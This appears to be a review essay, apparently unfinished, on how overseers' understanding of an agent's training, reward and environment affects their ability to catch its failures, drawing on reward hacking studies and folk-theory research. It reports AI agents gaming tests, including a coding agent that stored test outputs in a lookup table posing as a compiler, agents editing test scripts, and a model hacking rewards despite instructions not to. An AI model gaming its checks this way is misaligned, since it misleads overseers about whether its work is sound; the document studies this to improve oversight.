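# How the mental models of overseers and operators shape their ability to catch agent failures

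## Overseers, agents and mental models

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person watches what the system does and steps in when it goes wrong. That person always has some picture of what the system is for, how its makers built it and where it tends to fail, which psychologists call a mental model. Companies that have people oversee AI systems must decide how much to teach them about those systems. The decision depends on whether overseers who correctly understand an agent's training, reward and environment catch more of its failures than those who don't, which is an empirical question.

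An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and taking actions. One example is a program that reads a bug report, opens and edits files, runs the tests and tries again. An overseer is a person responsible for noticing when an agent goes wrong and for stepping in or reporting it. An operator is a person who runs an automated system while it works, such as a pilot, a driver or a developer using a coding agent. One person often fills both roles, as when a developer starts a coding agent and then decides whether to accept its work.

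Training is the process that shapes an agent's behaviour before anyone puts the agent to use. In reinforcement learning, the form of training that matters most here, the agent tries actions, a program or a person gives the results a score, called the reward, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The environment is everything the agent can observe and act on, such as a video game level or a folder of files with a set of commands. Designers rarely have a direct measure of what they want, so they choose a reward that stands in for it.

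### Reward hacking and goal misgeneralization

Reward hacking is scoring well on the reward while failing at what the designers wanted. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case, in which an agent was trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none directly for progress around it. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The boat would have looked broken to a viewer who believed that the reward was for racing, but someone who knew what earned points could have understood its behavior at once.

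The gap between reward and purpose can be much harder to see. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents to control cars joining a simulated motorway. The aim was to shorten journeys, but the reward measured average speed. Agents with small neural networks merged their cars into the traffic. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road, which kept the more numerous cars on the motorway moving fast but left passengers in the stopped cars stuck. The behaviour changed abruptly as the networks grew. An overseer who had learned what to expect by watching a small agent would have understood that agent accurately but would not have predicted what the larger ones did.

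Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent that behaved well in training competently pursues the wrong goal in new surroundings. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent must dodge obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned a reward, of 10, so the reward matched the designers' wish exactly. In training, however, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. The agent had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward throughout training as going for the coin.

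In CoinRun, goal misgeneralization fell sharply once Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels. Shah and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level went on to find coins anywhere. A person who knew only the reward could not have told these agents from the ones that misgeneralized. Watching them on ordinary training levels would not have helped much either, because agents with either goal run to the right. Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to decide whether their agent was moving right or heading for the wall behind the coin.

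The two failures also affect the score differently. In reward hacking the score stays high, so overseers can't detect the failure by watching it. In goal misgeneralization the score drops in the new surroundings, but overseers will notice only if they still measure it there.

### A coding agent that games its tests

Both cases above come from games and simulations. Software development now supplies the same problem at work, because developers commonly judge an agent's code by running automated tests on it. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 programs to build, from a reader for a simple data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. The researchers kept back a second set, which combined the same features as real use would and added no new requirements. They defined the reward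 hacking gap as

Δ = s_val − s_test,

where s_val is the share of visible tests that a program passes and s_test is the share of hidden ones.

In the most blatant case, the agent Codex had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" then looked up each input in the table and printed the stored output. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The software that steered the run selected candidates by their scores on the visible tests, so it kept the lookup table instead of the real compiler.

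Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built parts that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, because its code for joining tables shared no information with its code for grouping rows. This is a silent failure, meaning that it triggers no error message or failed check. Zhao and colleagues also count it as reward hacking, which stretches the term, since some of the gap between visible and hidden test scores may reflect inability. When they added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap shrank from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task. The cause matters less for oversight than the fact that all the agents came close to a perfect visible score, whatever the quality of their programs. The largest gaps also widened with the size of the job,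 by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in lines of code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

### What a mental model is

The idea that people think with internal models goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) proposed that a creature with a "small-scale model" of the world in its head can use it to try out actions before taking them. In his account, the mind translates an outside event into symbols, works on the symbols to reach new ones, and translates these back into a prediction. The model need not look like the thing it models. Craik's example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that combines oscillations in the way the tide does. He added that every such model is an analogy and must break down somewhere.

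Philip Johnson-Laird independently developed a theory of mental models from studying how people understand language. In *Mental Models* (1983), he argued that people understand the world by building inner replicas of the relations among objects and events. According to *Reasoning about possibilities*, a later account of the theory, Craik thought reasoning relied on verbal rules, whereas Johnson-Laird explained it through models too. He also held that a model's structure matches that of the situation it represents as far as possible.

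Donald Norman brought the concept to the use of machines, which makes his version the most useful for oversight. Norman (1983), in *Some Observations on Mental Models*, separated four things that are easy to run together:

- the target system, t, which here is the agent;
- the conceptual model, C(t), an accurate description that designers or teachers draw up;
- the user's mental model, M(t), which is what the person actually believes;
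- the researcher's reconstruction of that mental model, C(M(t)).

A researcher checks whether an overseer's understanding is accurate by comparing M(t), the overseer's mental model of the system, with C(t), the conceptual model of that system. The researcher can't observe M(t) directly and has to use C(M(t)), a model of the overseer's mental model. This comparison is harder for trained agents than for calculators because an agent's designers can write down the reward and the training tasks but may not know which goal the agent learned from them, as CoinRun shows. In that case, C(t) is an incomplete standard for judging the overseer's accuracy.

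Norman watched people use calculators, text editors, cameras and other devices, and concluded that their mental models were incomplete, unstable and hard to "run" in the head, and that people confused similar devices with one another. Experienced calculator users pressed the CLEAR key several times before every problem, on every machine, although only one of the types studied needed clearing. The habit took little effort and saved them from having to remember which type needed it. An overseer who moves between several coding agents might adopt blanket rules for the same reason.

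A functional mental model is knowledge of what a system does and how to use it. A structural mental model is knowledge of how it works inside, including how it was trained. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) treats the structural model as building on the functional one. A developer with a functional model of a coding agent knows how to phrase a request and that short tasks go better than long ones. A developer who also had a structural model would know that training scored the agent by its test results. According to *Mental models*, course notes from the University of California, Irvine, functional models suit everyday use, while structural models suit breakdowns and are hard to acquire from use alone. If that is right, overseers have a problem, because their job is to deal with breakdowns but they get most of their knowledge from use.

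A folk theory is an informal explanation of a system that people build from experience and hearsay, and it may be correct. It is narrower than a mental model, which is everything that one person uses to predict a system, including half-remembered instructions and doubts about their own knowledge. Folk theories can also pass from person to person. A developer who hears from colleagues that an agent "gets lazy" on long jobs, and believes it, has added a folk theory to their mental model.

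### What each kind of knowledge lets an overseer expect

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to resolve a complaint that invoices mixing euros and dollars show the wrong total. The agent's developers trained it on thousands of short repair jobs and gave it a reward of 1 when every test passed and 0 otherwise. The agent can read and edit every file in the company's code, run commands and look through the history of changes, but it cannot see real customers' invoices. After an hour it reports that all tests pass, and an overseer has to accept or reject the change.

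An overseer who knows that the agent was rewarded for passing tests knows that it was not rewarded for anything the tests leave out. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes passing tests as a proxy for working code and notes that cheating that succeeds during training becomes more likely afterwards. The overseer can therefore expect code that handles the invoices in the tests and little else, and can try an invoice that the tests do not contain. The same check would have exposed the fake compiler, whose table had no entry for a new program. An overseer who thinks that expert reviewers scored the agent for careful work has less reason to run this check.

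Knowing the reward does not tell the overseer how often to expect trouble. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in stronger models, Pan and colleagues often found more reward hacking in more capable agents, and Rogero calls the evidence mixed. The overseer also cannot assume that a carefully worded request will prevent reward hacking. In a 2025 test by the evaluation organisation METR, whose figures Rogero reproduces, a model hacked its reward in 80 percent of attempts, both with and without a prompt asking it not to cheat.

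Knowing how the agent was trained can alert an overseer to a different fault. If the error in every practice job lay in the file that the failing test named, "repair the cause" and "rewrite the named file" would have earned the same reward, just as reaching the coin and running right did in CoinRun. When the company's error lies in a shared currency library, the agent may then skilfully rewrite the invoice file and leave the library alone. An overseer who knows what the agent practised has a reason to open the library and check other programs that depend on it.

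The environment determines which shortcuts an agent can take. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) placed agents in a folder that held the problem, a solution file, the test cases and the script that ran them, all of which the agents could edit. An agent could write the expected answers into its solution, have the solution read them from the test file when it ran, or alter the script so that every test passed. An overseer who knows that the invoice agent has similar access should look first for changes to the tests. If the company locks those files, the overseer can skip that check and spend the time elsewhere.

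What an agent can read matters as well as what it can edit. *Reward Hacking Is Swamping Model Intelligence Gains* (Cursor, 2026) examined runs on SWE-bench Pro, a set of repair tasks drawn from software projects. In 63 percent of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successful repairs, the agent had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. When the project history was sealed and internet access restricted, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent. In the invoice case, the agent can read the project history, so it may have restored an old patch that somebody withdrew for good reason. It has no access to real invoices, so it cannot have tried its code on the odd entries that customers produce.

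### Three expectations about the effect of knowledge

The invoice case suggests that knowledge helps by directing attention. Nobody can read everything a coding agent writes on a long job, so an overseer's success depends on where they look. Research on aircraft and other safety-critical systems supports this. Rismani and colleagues summarise it as evidence that people with more complete and accurate mental models can better monitor a system, anticipate its failures and intervene. If so, an informed overseer should find more failures in the same time, especially silent ones, which nothing else would reveal.

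Knowing how an agent works might also make people overconfident. They may trust it more than their understanding warrants, or check only for the failures they know about. Rismani and colleagues expected such knowledge to help, but found signs of overconfidence. They asked 48 people to write cover letters with an AI assistant that sometimes suggested faulty English. Participants who had watched a video on how the assistant worked understood it better and found it easier to use, but their letters contained more grammatical errors than those of participants who had learned only how to use it. However, the planted errors were a hard test for structural knowledge, since knowing how a language model produces text gives little help in finding a misspelt word.

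Good English and patient reading are enough to catch a misspelt word, which suggests that knowledge of the agent matters less than skill at the task and time spent checking. An accountant who understands currency rounding and works through ten real invoices may find the error without having heard of rewards. If so, some of the apparent benefit of understanding agents could come from task skill, since experienced people tend to have both. A fair comparison has to hold skill and checking time constant and vary only what the overseers know about the agent. But checking time may be part of the effect, since a person who learns that an agent games its tests may check for longer.

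The comparison also has to include false alarms. Knowledge may make an overseer better at telling failures from sound work (sensitivity), or it may only change how much evidence they need before raising an alarm (the criterion). An overseer who has just read about reward hacking and now rejects half of all changes will catch more failures, even if they are no better at telling bad code from good.

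## Folk theories people form of algorithms

Overseers form beliefs about how a system works even when nobody has taught them about it. Researchers have studied such folk theories among people who use thermostats, home computers, social-media feeds and partly automated cars, mostly by interviewing them. The interviews show in detail what people believe and where their beliefs come from, but the researchers seldom measured whether those beliefs help people notice faults.

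### Two theories of the thermostat

*Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (Kempton, 1986) describes two theories that Americans hold about their home thermostats. According to the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off to keep the room near the chosen setting. The furnace runs at a constant rate, so the dial affects only how long it stays on. According to the valve theory, the dial controls how much heat the furnace gives out, as a tap controls the flow of water. Heating engineers consider the feedback theory simplified but essentially correct, and the valve theory wrong.

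Bill, a well-educated man, gave Kempton the clearest account of the valve theory. He compared the thermostat dial to a car's accelerator and thought a house stayed at an even temperature because the person at the dial balanced the heat coming in against the heat leaking out. Two of the 12 people in Kempton's detailed interviews held the whole theory, and at least three more held part of it. In a Welsh study that Kempton cites, 62 percent of residents thought a cold house would warm up faster with the thermostat turned to full. Kempton estimated that between a quarter and a half of Americans used at least part of the valve theory.

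The two theories lead to different advice, and the valve theory's advice is often good:

| Question | Valve theory | Feedback theory | In a real house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should you turn the dial up when it is colder outside? | Yes | No | Often yes, because some rooms cool more than the one with the thermostat |
| Should you set the dial high when you come into a cold house? | Yes, the house heats faster | No, the furnace runs at one rate | The furnace works no faster, but you feel warm sooner because the air gets hotter |
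| Does a lower setting at night save fuel? | Yes | Some holders say no | Yes, because a cooler house loses less heat |
| Do you need to keep adjusting the dial? | Yes | No | Mostly no |

A wrong theory of the thermostat can still give the right answer about whether turning the heating down at night saves fuel. One woman told Kempton that her husband saw no point in doing so, because he thought the furnace would burn as much fuel warming the house again. He understood the thermostat but had no theory of how houses lose heat. The valve theory works here without a theory of heat loss, because it links a lower setting directly to less fuel. Kempton concluded that a good theory for designing thermostats may not be a good theory for using them.

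Kempton's evidence about behaviour was weaker than his evidence about belief. Automatic recorders had logged the thermostat settings in 26 New Jersey townhouses. In one house the setting usually changed when the occupants got up, went out or went to bed, which fits the feedback theory. In another it changed at least hourly whenever someone seemed to be awake, which fits the valve theory. But Kempton had not interviewed either household, and he noted that a family quarrel over the temperature could also explain the frequent changes.

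Kempton judged the theories by comfort, effort and fuel, not by how well they help people catch faults. The feedback theory should be better for that. If the switch sticks and the furnace keeps running, someone who expects the thermostat to stop the furnace at 20 degrees can tell at 25 degrees that something has broken. Someone who thinks of the dial as a valve expects a high setting to overheat the house, so they will turn it down and may suspect a fault only when that makes no difference. Bill remembered a house where he could not leave the heating on all night, and supposed that its thermostat was a kind that did not regulate itself. He may have been right, but he would have supposed the same thing if the thermostat had been broken.

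### Theories of viruses and hackers

Home computer users face a harder version of this problem, because someone is trying to hide the fault. In *Folk Models of Home Computer Security*, Wash (2010) identified eight folk models among these users, four of viruses and other malicious software and four of hackers. People used these models to choose security software, decide which expert advice to follow, and justify ignoring the rest.

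Wash used the folk models to explain why botnets are so hard to eliminate. A botnet is a network of home computers that attackers have taken over and use to attack other people. According to Wash, botnets exploit gaps in the folk models, so many users take no steps against them. For example, a user who expects a virus to damage their own computer has little reason to suspect a virus that leaves the computer working and harms a stranger. A folk model may be right about the attacks it covers but leave the user unprepared for others.

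In security, as in heating, a wrong theory can lead to the right action. Wash and Rader (2011) made this argument in *Influencing Mental Models of Security* and proposed finding ways to shape people's models instead of trying to turn everyone into an expert. Their later study of American internet users, *Too Much Knowledge?* (Wash and Rader, 2015), found that people with weakly held beliefs about viruses and hackers were the least likely to say that they took protective action. People may need a definite theory, correct or not, before they act at all. But the protective actions were self-reported, and people with weakly held beliefs may simply care less about security.

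### Theories of social-media feeds

An algorithm selects the posts in each user's social-media feed, and the user normally can't see what it has left out. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, chosen to resemble the American population in gender, age, ethnicity and social class. They asked each person to imagine that a friend had shared a public post, then asked whether it would appear in the person's feed. Twenty-five of the 40 did not know that Facebook filtered the feed.

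Rader and Gray surveyed Facebook users in the same year and found that most did know they were not seeing everything. Part of the difference may be due to the wording of their question. They asked directly whether the feed showed every post that friends made, which may have suggested a filter to some people. Their respondents also gave a wide range of explanations, so knowing that a filter existed did not lead them to agree on how it worked.

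Of the 15 people in Eslami and colleagues' study who knew about the filter, 12 had noticed that they saw some friends far more often than others. One had about 900 friends and seemed to see only 30 of them. Seven reasoned that Facebook must filter posts because there were too many to show, and three had heard about it from other people or the news. Some gave more than one reason.

The people who knew about the filter used Facebook more actively than the others. They visited about 27 times a day on average, against seven for the rest, and all of them posted and had adjusted their feed settings. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew about the filter, probably because Facebook shows managers how many people each post has reached. Those who knew had not been on Facebook longer, and the two groups did not differ noticeably in their number of friends or in the share of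 friends' posts they saw. Eslami and colleagues concluded that people do not learn about an algorithm just by seeing its output. The evidence is a correlation in a small sample, and people who already know about a filter have more reason to change its settings. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that overseers will learn about an agent just by watching it for long enough.

The researchers built a tool called FeedVis, which showed participants what they had been missing by placing each person's feed beside everything their friends had posted. A second paper from the project, *First I "like" it, then I hide it* (2016), reported ten folk theories from interviews with 40 users before, during and after they saw such displays. Quartz's *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious* lists all ten. Under the Personal Engagement Theory, people see more of the friends they interact with. Under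 the Global Popularity Theory, posts with many likes and comments reach more people. Other participants thought the feed favoured original photographs, plain text, new friends or people from the same group. Some thought it picked posts at random, and others thought Facebook was all-seeing and impossible to understand.

Some of these theories are more useful than others. When the researchers asked participants how they would change what appeared in their feeds, the participants drew on only two of the ten theories: the Personal Engagement Theory and the Control Panel Theory, which holds that the user's own settings shape the feed. Eight of the 40 participants couldn't think of any way to do it. The theories should also differ in how much they help people detect faults. Someone who believes that commenting on a friend's posts brings more of them can be surprised when it doesn't, but someone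 who believes that the feed is random, or that Facebook knows best in ways nobody can understand, has no particular expectation for the feed to violate.

French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, collected metaphors for the Facebook feed and Twitter in a study of 3,375 people. To reduce the metaphors to a few underlying theories, they applied factor analysis, a statistical method that finds answers that tend to go together, to data from 1,547 people. They repeated the analysis with a sample of 1,597. This method can show how common a theory is, which 40 interviews cannot. However, a metaphor probably reveals more about a person's attitude to a system than about what they expect it to do next.

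### How theories form and why people keep several

In *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues (2018) examined where folk theories come from. They interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25 about the platform they posted to most (Facebook, Instagram or Twitter). As participants mentioned factors, the interviewer wrote each one on a card. Participants then arranged their cards to show how they thought the platform chose who would see a post. Most produced a ranked list or a simple flowchart. The interviewer asked what each card's position was based on, then offered cards for factors the participant had not mentioned.

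Participants drew on information from inside and outside the platform, and most of their theories combined several sources. Direct experience often matters most when it is surprising, as when a close friend mentions a post that never appeared. The interface supplies further cues, such as a count of likes or a menu for hiding posts, and people use these to guess at what they can't see. People can also form theories from gossip and news, without direct experience. In 2017 DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz published a study of tweets reacting to a news report that Twitter would replace its chronological timeline with an algorithmic one, in which people had theories about an algorithm they had not yet used.

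Theories built from such scraps often conflict. According to the cognitive science research that DeVito and colleagues review, people care little whether their folk theories are consistent, and new theories can coexist with old ones or merge with them. A theory only has to be good enough for the task at hand, and people seldom need two at once. Kempton suspected that most people held some mixture of the valve and feedback theories.

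Bill, for example, remembered his parents' furnace switching itself on and off during the night, which the valve theory could not explain. He kept the theory by deciding that some sophisticated thermostats regulated themselves and that his parents had one. Seven months later he told Kempton that he had thought of this only because of the interview, had since forgotten it, and had probably gone back to using his thermostat as before. So an observation that contradicts a folk theory may produce only an exception to it, and the exception may not last. Bill's case also shows that interview questions can create the beliefs they are meant to record.

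Users' own behaviour also changes what an algorithmic feed shows them, which makes their theories about it harder to test. A person who believes that liking a friend's posts brings up more of them will like more posts from favourite friends, and may then see more from those friends. This seems to confirm the theory, but the person does not know whether the same posts would have appeared without the likes. Facebook gave users little feedback that could have shown whether the theory was right.

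### What drivers think their cars can see

Folk theories matter more when a mistake can cause a crash. Semi-autonomous cars control steering and speed, but the driver has to watch the road or be ready to take over. For *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 American owners about times when their car did something unexpected. All had driven their cars for at least six months, and 12 drove Teslas.

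Many of the drivers' theories were about what the car could "see". One driver said the car tried to stop at the crest of a hill because it couldn't see the road beyond. Another had watched it swerve around a deer but drive straight through large boxes and potholes, and a third thought it avoided only things that looked like traffic cones. One driver thought busy streets gave the car too much to sense, so it stopped and would not move, while another, who had crossed Montana and North Dakota, thought empty roads gave it too little input to keep going. Perry and Ammari warn that the overload theory may project a human weakness onto the car and could lead drivers to trust it or intervene at the wrong times.

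Drivers also learned rules about where the car failed, which Perry and Ammari call "negative folk theories". At a construction site, one driver found that the painted line ran under a concrete barrier, and he grabbed the wheel to steer away. He now treats a line that leads under a barrier as a sure sign to take control. Another learned that his car slowed too late when it left a highway for a rural road. These rules are useful for oversight because drivers can use them to decide when to step in, without knowing how the cameras work. But people learn them from failures they have already met or heard about, so the rules give little warning of new kinds of failure.

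The drivers had the most trouble explaining phantom braking, in which the car brakes sharply for no visible reason. One guessed that the front camera had mistaken the road ahead for a hole, and another blamed the shadows of bridges. Neither could check their explanation. The first driver's family talked about "the latest bout" of braking, and Perry and Ammari suggest that the bouts might follow software updates. If so, a rule that a driver learned under one version might fail under the next.

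None of the 16 drivers knew whether others had run into the same problems. News reports provided some of this information, and one driver used some features less after reading about a crash that the manufacturer blamed on a driver's aggressive settings. Perry and Ammari did not compare the theories with the cars' actual design or measure how well people intervened, so their interviews can't show whether drivers with better theories are safer. Experiments on drivers address that question more directly.

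### Turning a suspicion into a test

A folk theory is most useful for detection when it leads someone to run a test. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes how ordinary users detect, understand and investigate harmful behaviour in the algorithms they use. It divides these everyday audits into four phases, though not every audit completes them all. A user notices a problem, tells others about it, and works with them to form and test hypotheses. Ideally, the company then fixes the problem.

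In one of their examples, a researcher named Sweeney searched Google and found her own name beside an advertisement that linked it to an arrest record. One such advertisement could have been a coincidence, so she systematically audited how Google delivered its advertisements. Eslami and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that the advertisements about arrest records were unevenly distributed by race. To establish this, Sweeney needed a suspicion about which people were affected and a comparison that could have proved it wrong, but she did not need to know how Google selected advertisements.

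Sweeney was a trained researcher, but groups of ordinary users have done something similar. Twitter users audited the site's image cropping after a researcher named Madland posted a picture to show that Zoom's software had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face and had erased him from a video call. Twitter automatically cropped the picture to show only Madland, who is white. Madland posted about that too, and other users began uploading their own pictures to see whom the algorithm would keep. They built on one another's results and offered evidence for and against the pattern. Shen and colleagues write that the users exposed racial discrimination, with the algorithm focusing on white faces and cropping out Black ones.

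Twitter had said that it tested the cropping algorithm for bias before using it. According to Shen and colleagues, the tests missed the problem because people used the algorithm in ways that the company's team had not foreseen. Shen and colleagues also describe a team that spent many months removing gender and racial bias from image-captioning software. After the release, users found that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as churches. The developers in both cases surely knew more than the users about how the software worked. But the users gave it different images, and some could recognise errors that the developers had not thought to look for.

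A test of this kind can succeed even if the theory behind it is partly wrong, because the result depends on what the algorithm does, not on why the tester expected it. For example, some small business owners suspected that Yelp, a review site, filtered reviews to punish businesses that didn't advertise. They could in principle have shown that Yelp treated them worse and still been wrong about the motive. A wrong theory is more of a problem later, when someone has to find the cause and fix it.

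Shen and colleagues chose well-known cases in which users had found something worth investigating. These cases show that people without technical knowledge can catch faults that experts miss, but not how often they do so or how many of their suspicions are false alarms. We therefore can't judge from them whether people with more accurate theories are better auditors. The cases do suggest that it helps when many people compare results, which the drivers Perry and Ammari interviewed could not do.

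### Faults explained away

A folk theory can also stop someone from looking further by supplying an innocent explanation. The Facebook users who thought they saw every post still noticed that some friends were absent from their feeds. Because their theory did not include a filter, they attributed these absences to their own behavior or their friends'. Some thought they had scrolled too fast or visited too rarely. Seven thought the missing friends never posted, and a few thought those friends had left Facebook. One participant had concluded from a friend's silence that the two of them were not close, a remark that Eslami and colleagues used in their title.

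Most of these people used Facebook every day, so they had evidence of the filter, but their theory made that evidence look ordinary. The algorithm's choices also sometimes differed from the ones they would have made. When the researchers let participants re-sort their friends by how often their posts should appear, participants moved an average of 43 percent of their friends to a different category. They moved only 17 percent of individual posts between "shown" and "hidden", and more than half came to appreciate the filter by the end of the study. But until they knew that the filter existed, they could not judge whether it was working well.

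People can also notice a pattern correctly and blame the wrong cause. Eslami and colleagues cite earlier research on Facebook users who blocked new mothers because they believed the women posted too many baby pictures. The pictures filled their feeds because other users liked them. One of Perry and Ammari's drivers said that her car had never handed back control without a reason, because it did so only when it lacked "the appropriate input". She may well have been right, but that explanation would fit almost any handover, including one caused by a software fault, so it could not have helped her tell a fault from missing input.

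Correcting a folk theory can change what people do. Eslami and colleagues wrote to their participants two to six months after showing them the hidden posts, and 30 of the 40 replied. Of these, 83 percent said they had changed how they used Facebook. Some switched to the chronological feed, and a few began visiting friends' pages to look for posts they might have missed. Visiting friends' pages is a check on the algorithm because it lets people compare their feed with posts the algorithm has not filtered. The evidence is self-reported, and people who had changed nothing may have been less likely to reply.

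Overseers of language-model agents could make the same mistake as the Facebook users. A developer who believes that a coding agent "gets lazy" on long jobs might blame laziness for a missing feature and ask the agent to try again. The agent may then produce another program that passes the visible tests but fails in use. If the developer suspected instead that the agent had built only what the tests checked, they could try using two features together that the tests had covered only separately. They would then find out whether the program worked, even if they were wrong about the cause.

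## What people infer from watching an agent learn

People who use a social-media feed or a partly automated car usually see only the finished system. Someone who watches an agent during training also sees its behaviour change, which should give them better evidence of what it is learning. But much of what changes is invisible, so observers tend to rely on ideas about how people learn.

### How reinforcement learning changes behaviour

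At each step of reinforcement learning, the agent tries an action, receives a reward (often zero) and updates its estimate of how good the action was. In a simple version called tabular Q-learning, the agent keeps a table with a number, Q(s, a), for each action a in each situation s. The number estimates the total reward that will follow, with later rewards counting for less. After each step the agent calculates how far off its estimate was:

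δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate for any action a′ available there, and γ is the weight given to later rewards. The agent then adds a fraction α of this error to Q(s, a).

Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Grounding Insight*, simulated a cleaning robot that learns this way on a grid of 64 squares. It earns 0.5 for cleaning a patch of dirt and 1 for reaching the exit, and loses 1 for breaking a vase. They set α to 0.1 and γ to 0.95. If all the estimates start at zero and the robot reaches the exit by chance, the error is 1, so the estimate for the last step rises to 0.1. The next time the robot takes that route, the estimate for the step before rises by 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.1, or 0.0095. The value spreads back one step per trip, so on a 14-step route with no other rewards, the robot would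 have to reach the exit 14 times before its estimate for the first step changed.

The agent also has to explore, because it can't learn the value of actions it never tries. The simulated robot initially chose a random action 10 percent of the time and otherwise took the action with the highest estimated value. Early in training, most estimates were about equal, so even its non-random choices had little basis, and it wandered about and broke vases.

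An observer can't see the estimates, and behaviour changes only when one action's estimate overtakes another's. In the simulation, the robot made large updates to its estimates during the first 2,400 steps, before it began to collect rewards noticeably more often. The estimates also kept changing after its behaviour had settled.

### What observers thought two robots were doing

In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) asked people what they thought was happening inside learning agents. Earlier research had mostly inferred teachers' beliefs from the feedback they gave, but feedback also changes what the agent does. Participants in these studies imagined themselves as teachers but only watched videos.

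Nine people took part in the first study, five of them students with some experience of reinforcement learning. They thought aloud as they watched a Q-learning agent learn FrozenLake, a game in which a character crosses a frozen lake without falling into holes. The researchers divided the interviews into 264 statements and found four common themes: the agent's decision making (50 mentions), its knowledge (36), its goals (23) and its learning mechanisms (18).

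One inference was that the agent aimed to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although it was not rewarded for safety. It learns to go around holes only because falling into one ends the attempt before it can earn the reward for reaching the exit. An observer who takes this for caution may expect the agent to be careful around other hazards too, but nothing in its training supports that expectation.

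The interviewers had asked what was going on in the agent's "brain", and the agent appeared on screen as an elf. Both may have encouraged people to describe it in human terms. The second study, an online questionnaire with 34 participants, used robots and more neutral questions, and added a second task and a second learning algorithm. In the navigation task, a Q-learning agent controlled a cleaning robot that had to pick up dirt, avoid vases and find the exit. In the manipulation task, a robot arm learned to push a box of medication across a table to where a patient could reach it. The arm used Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient, which replaces Q-learning's table with neural networks and so can handle a continuous range of movements. Its reward depended on distance, with a bonus of 1,000 for delivering the box.

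Participants watched an early, a middle and a late clip of each robot's training. After each clip they answered an open question on each of the four themes, which produced 816 responses. The researchers split these into 1,105 statements and found four kinds of inference within each theme:

| Theme | Kinds of inference | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Achieving the task; doing it well; learning about the surroundings; no goal | "to clean the room efficiently" |
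| Knowledge | Of the task; of how to do it; of the surroundings; no knowledge | "it has learned what furniture is" |
| Decision making | Undirected; based on experience; based on expected outcomes; none | "Calculating the right path where the dirt is" |
| Learning mechanisms | Exploring; feedback; reasoning; no learning | "it split the room into four quadrants" |

The cleaning robot had a table of numbers, with no concept of furniture and no division of the room into quadrants. Participants had read a simple introduction to reinforcement learning, but they explicitly mentioned reinforcement learning or machine learning in only eight cases. They had also read a description of the rewards, yet some thought the arm's goals included placing the medicine "safely". The story about a patient probably encouraged this, but the responses show that people can know the reward and still infer other goals.

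Participants were better at judging how well the robots were doing. Their estimates of how much each robot had learned rose from clip to clip. They thought the cleaning robot learned faster at first and the robot arm learned faster later, which matched the rewards the robots were earning. By the last clips, participants had almost stopped remarking on a robot's lack of knowledge.

The four themes are less certain. Participants rated all four as relevant, but the questionnaire included questions about each one, so it could hardly show that people naturally think in other terms. Hilpert and colleagues also did not measure how well independent coders agreed on the categories.

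### Three misreadings of learning

In 2026 Hilpert and colleagues reanalysed these responses, along with 204 answers about how participants would teach the robots, to see where observers misunderstood the learning process. They describe three patterns.

Observers often saw exploration as random or as a failure to learn. One wrote, "The robot is not learning here at all." Exploratory moves can be random by design, so observers who called the robot's choices random had a point, but it is a mistake to conclude that the robot learns nothing from them.

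Observers also overlooked gradual improvement and underestimated how long learning takes. One thought the robot had gained knowledge over three attempts, but that this knowledge "then vanishes" when it made another error. Another attributed a success to "an accidental movement". But an agent can learn from the reward that follows an accidental movement, as the simulated robot does when it reaches the exit by chance.

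Finally, observers thought the robot had its subgoals in the wrong order. One wrote that avoiding furniture was "clearly a primary goal" but that the robot got stuck when furniture was in the way. The robot may not have learned a route around the furniture yet.

Hilpert and colleagues conclude that people seem to equate visible success with learning. This would explain how participants followed the robots' progress so well but still misunderstood it. The researchers measured actual progress by each robot's rewards, which depend on its visible behavior, and not by changes in its estimates. The paper illustrates the three patterns with quotations but doesn't count how often each occurred. As a remedy, the researchers propose showing observers a running average of the size of δ, but they have tested this signal only in simulation.

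### Rewards as messages

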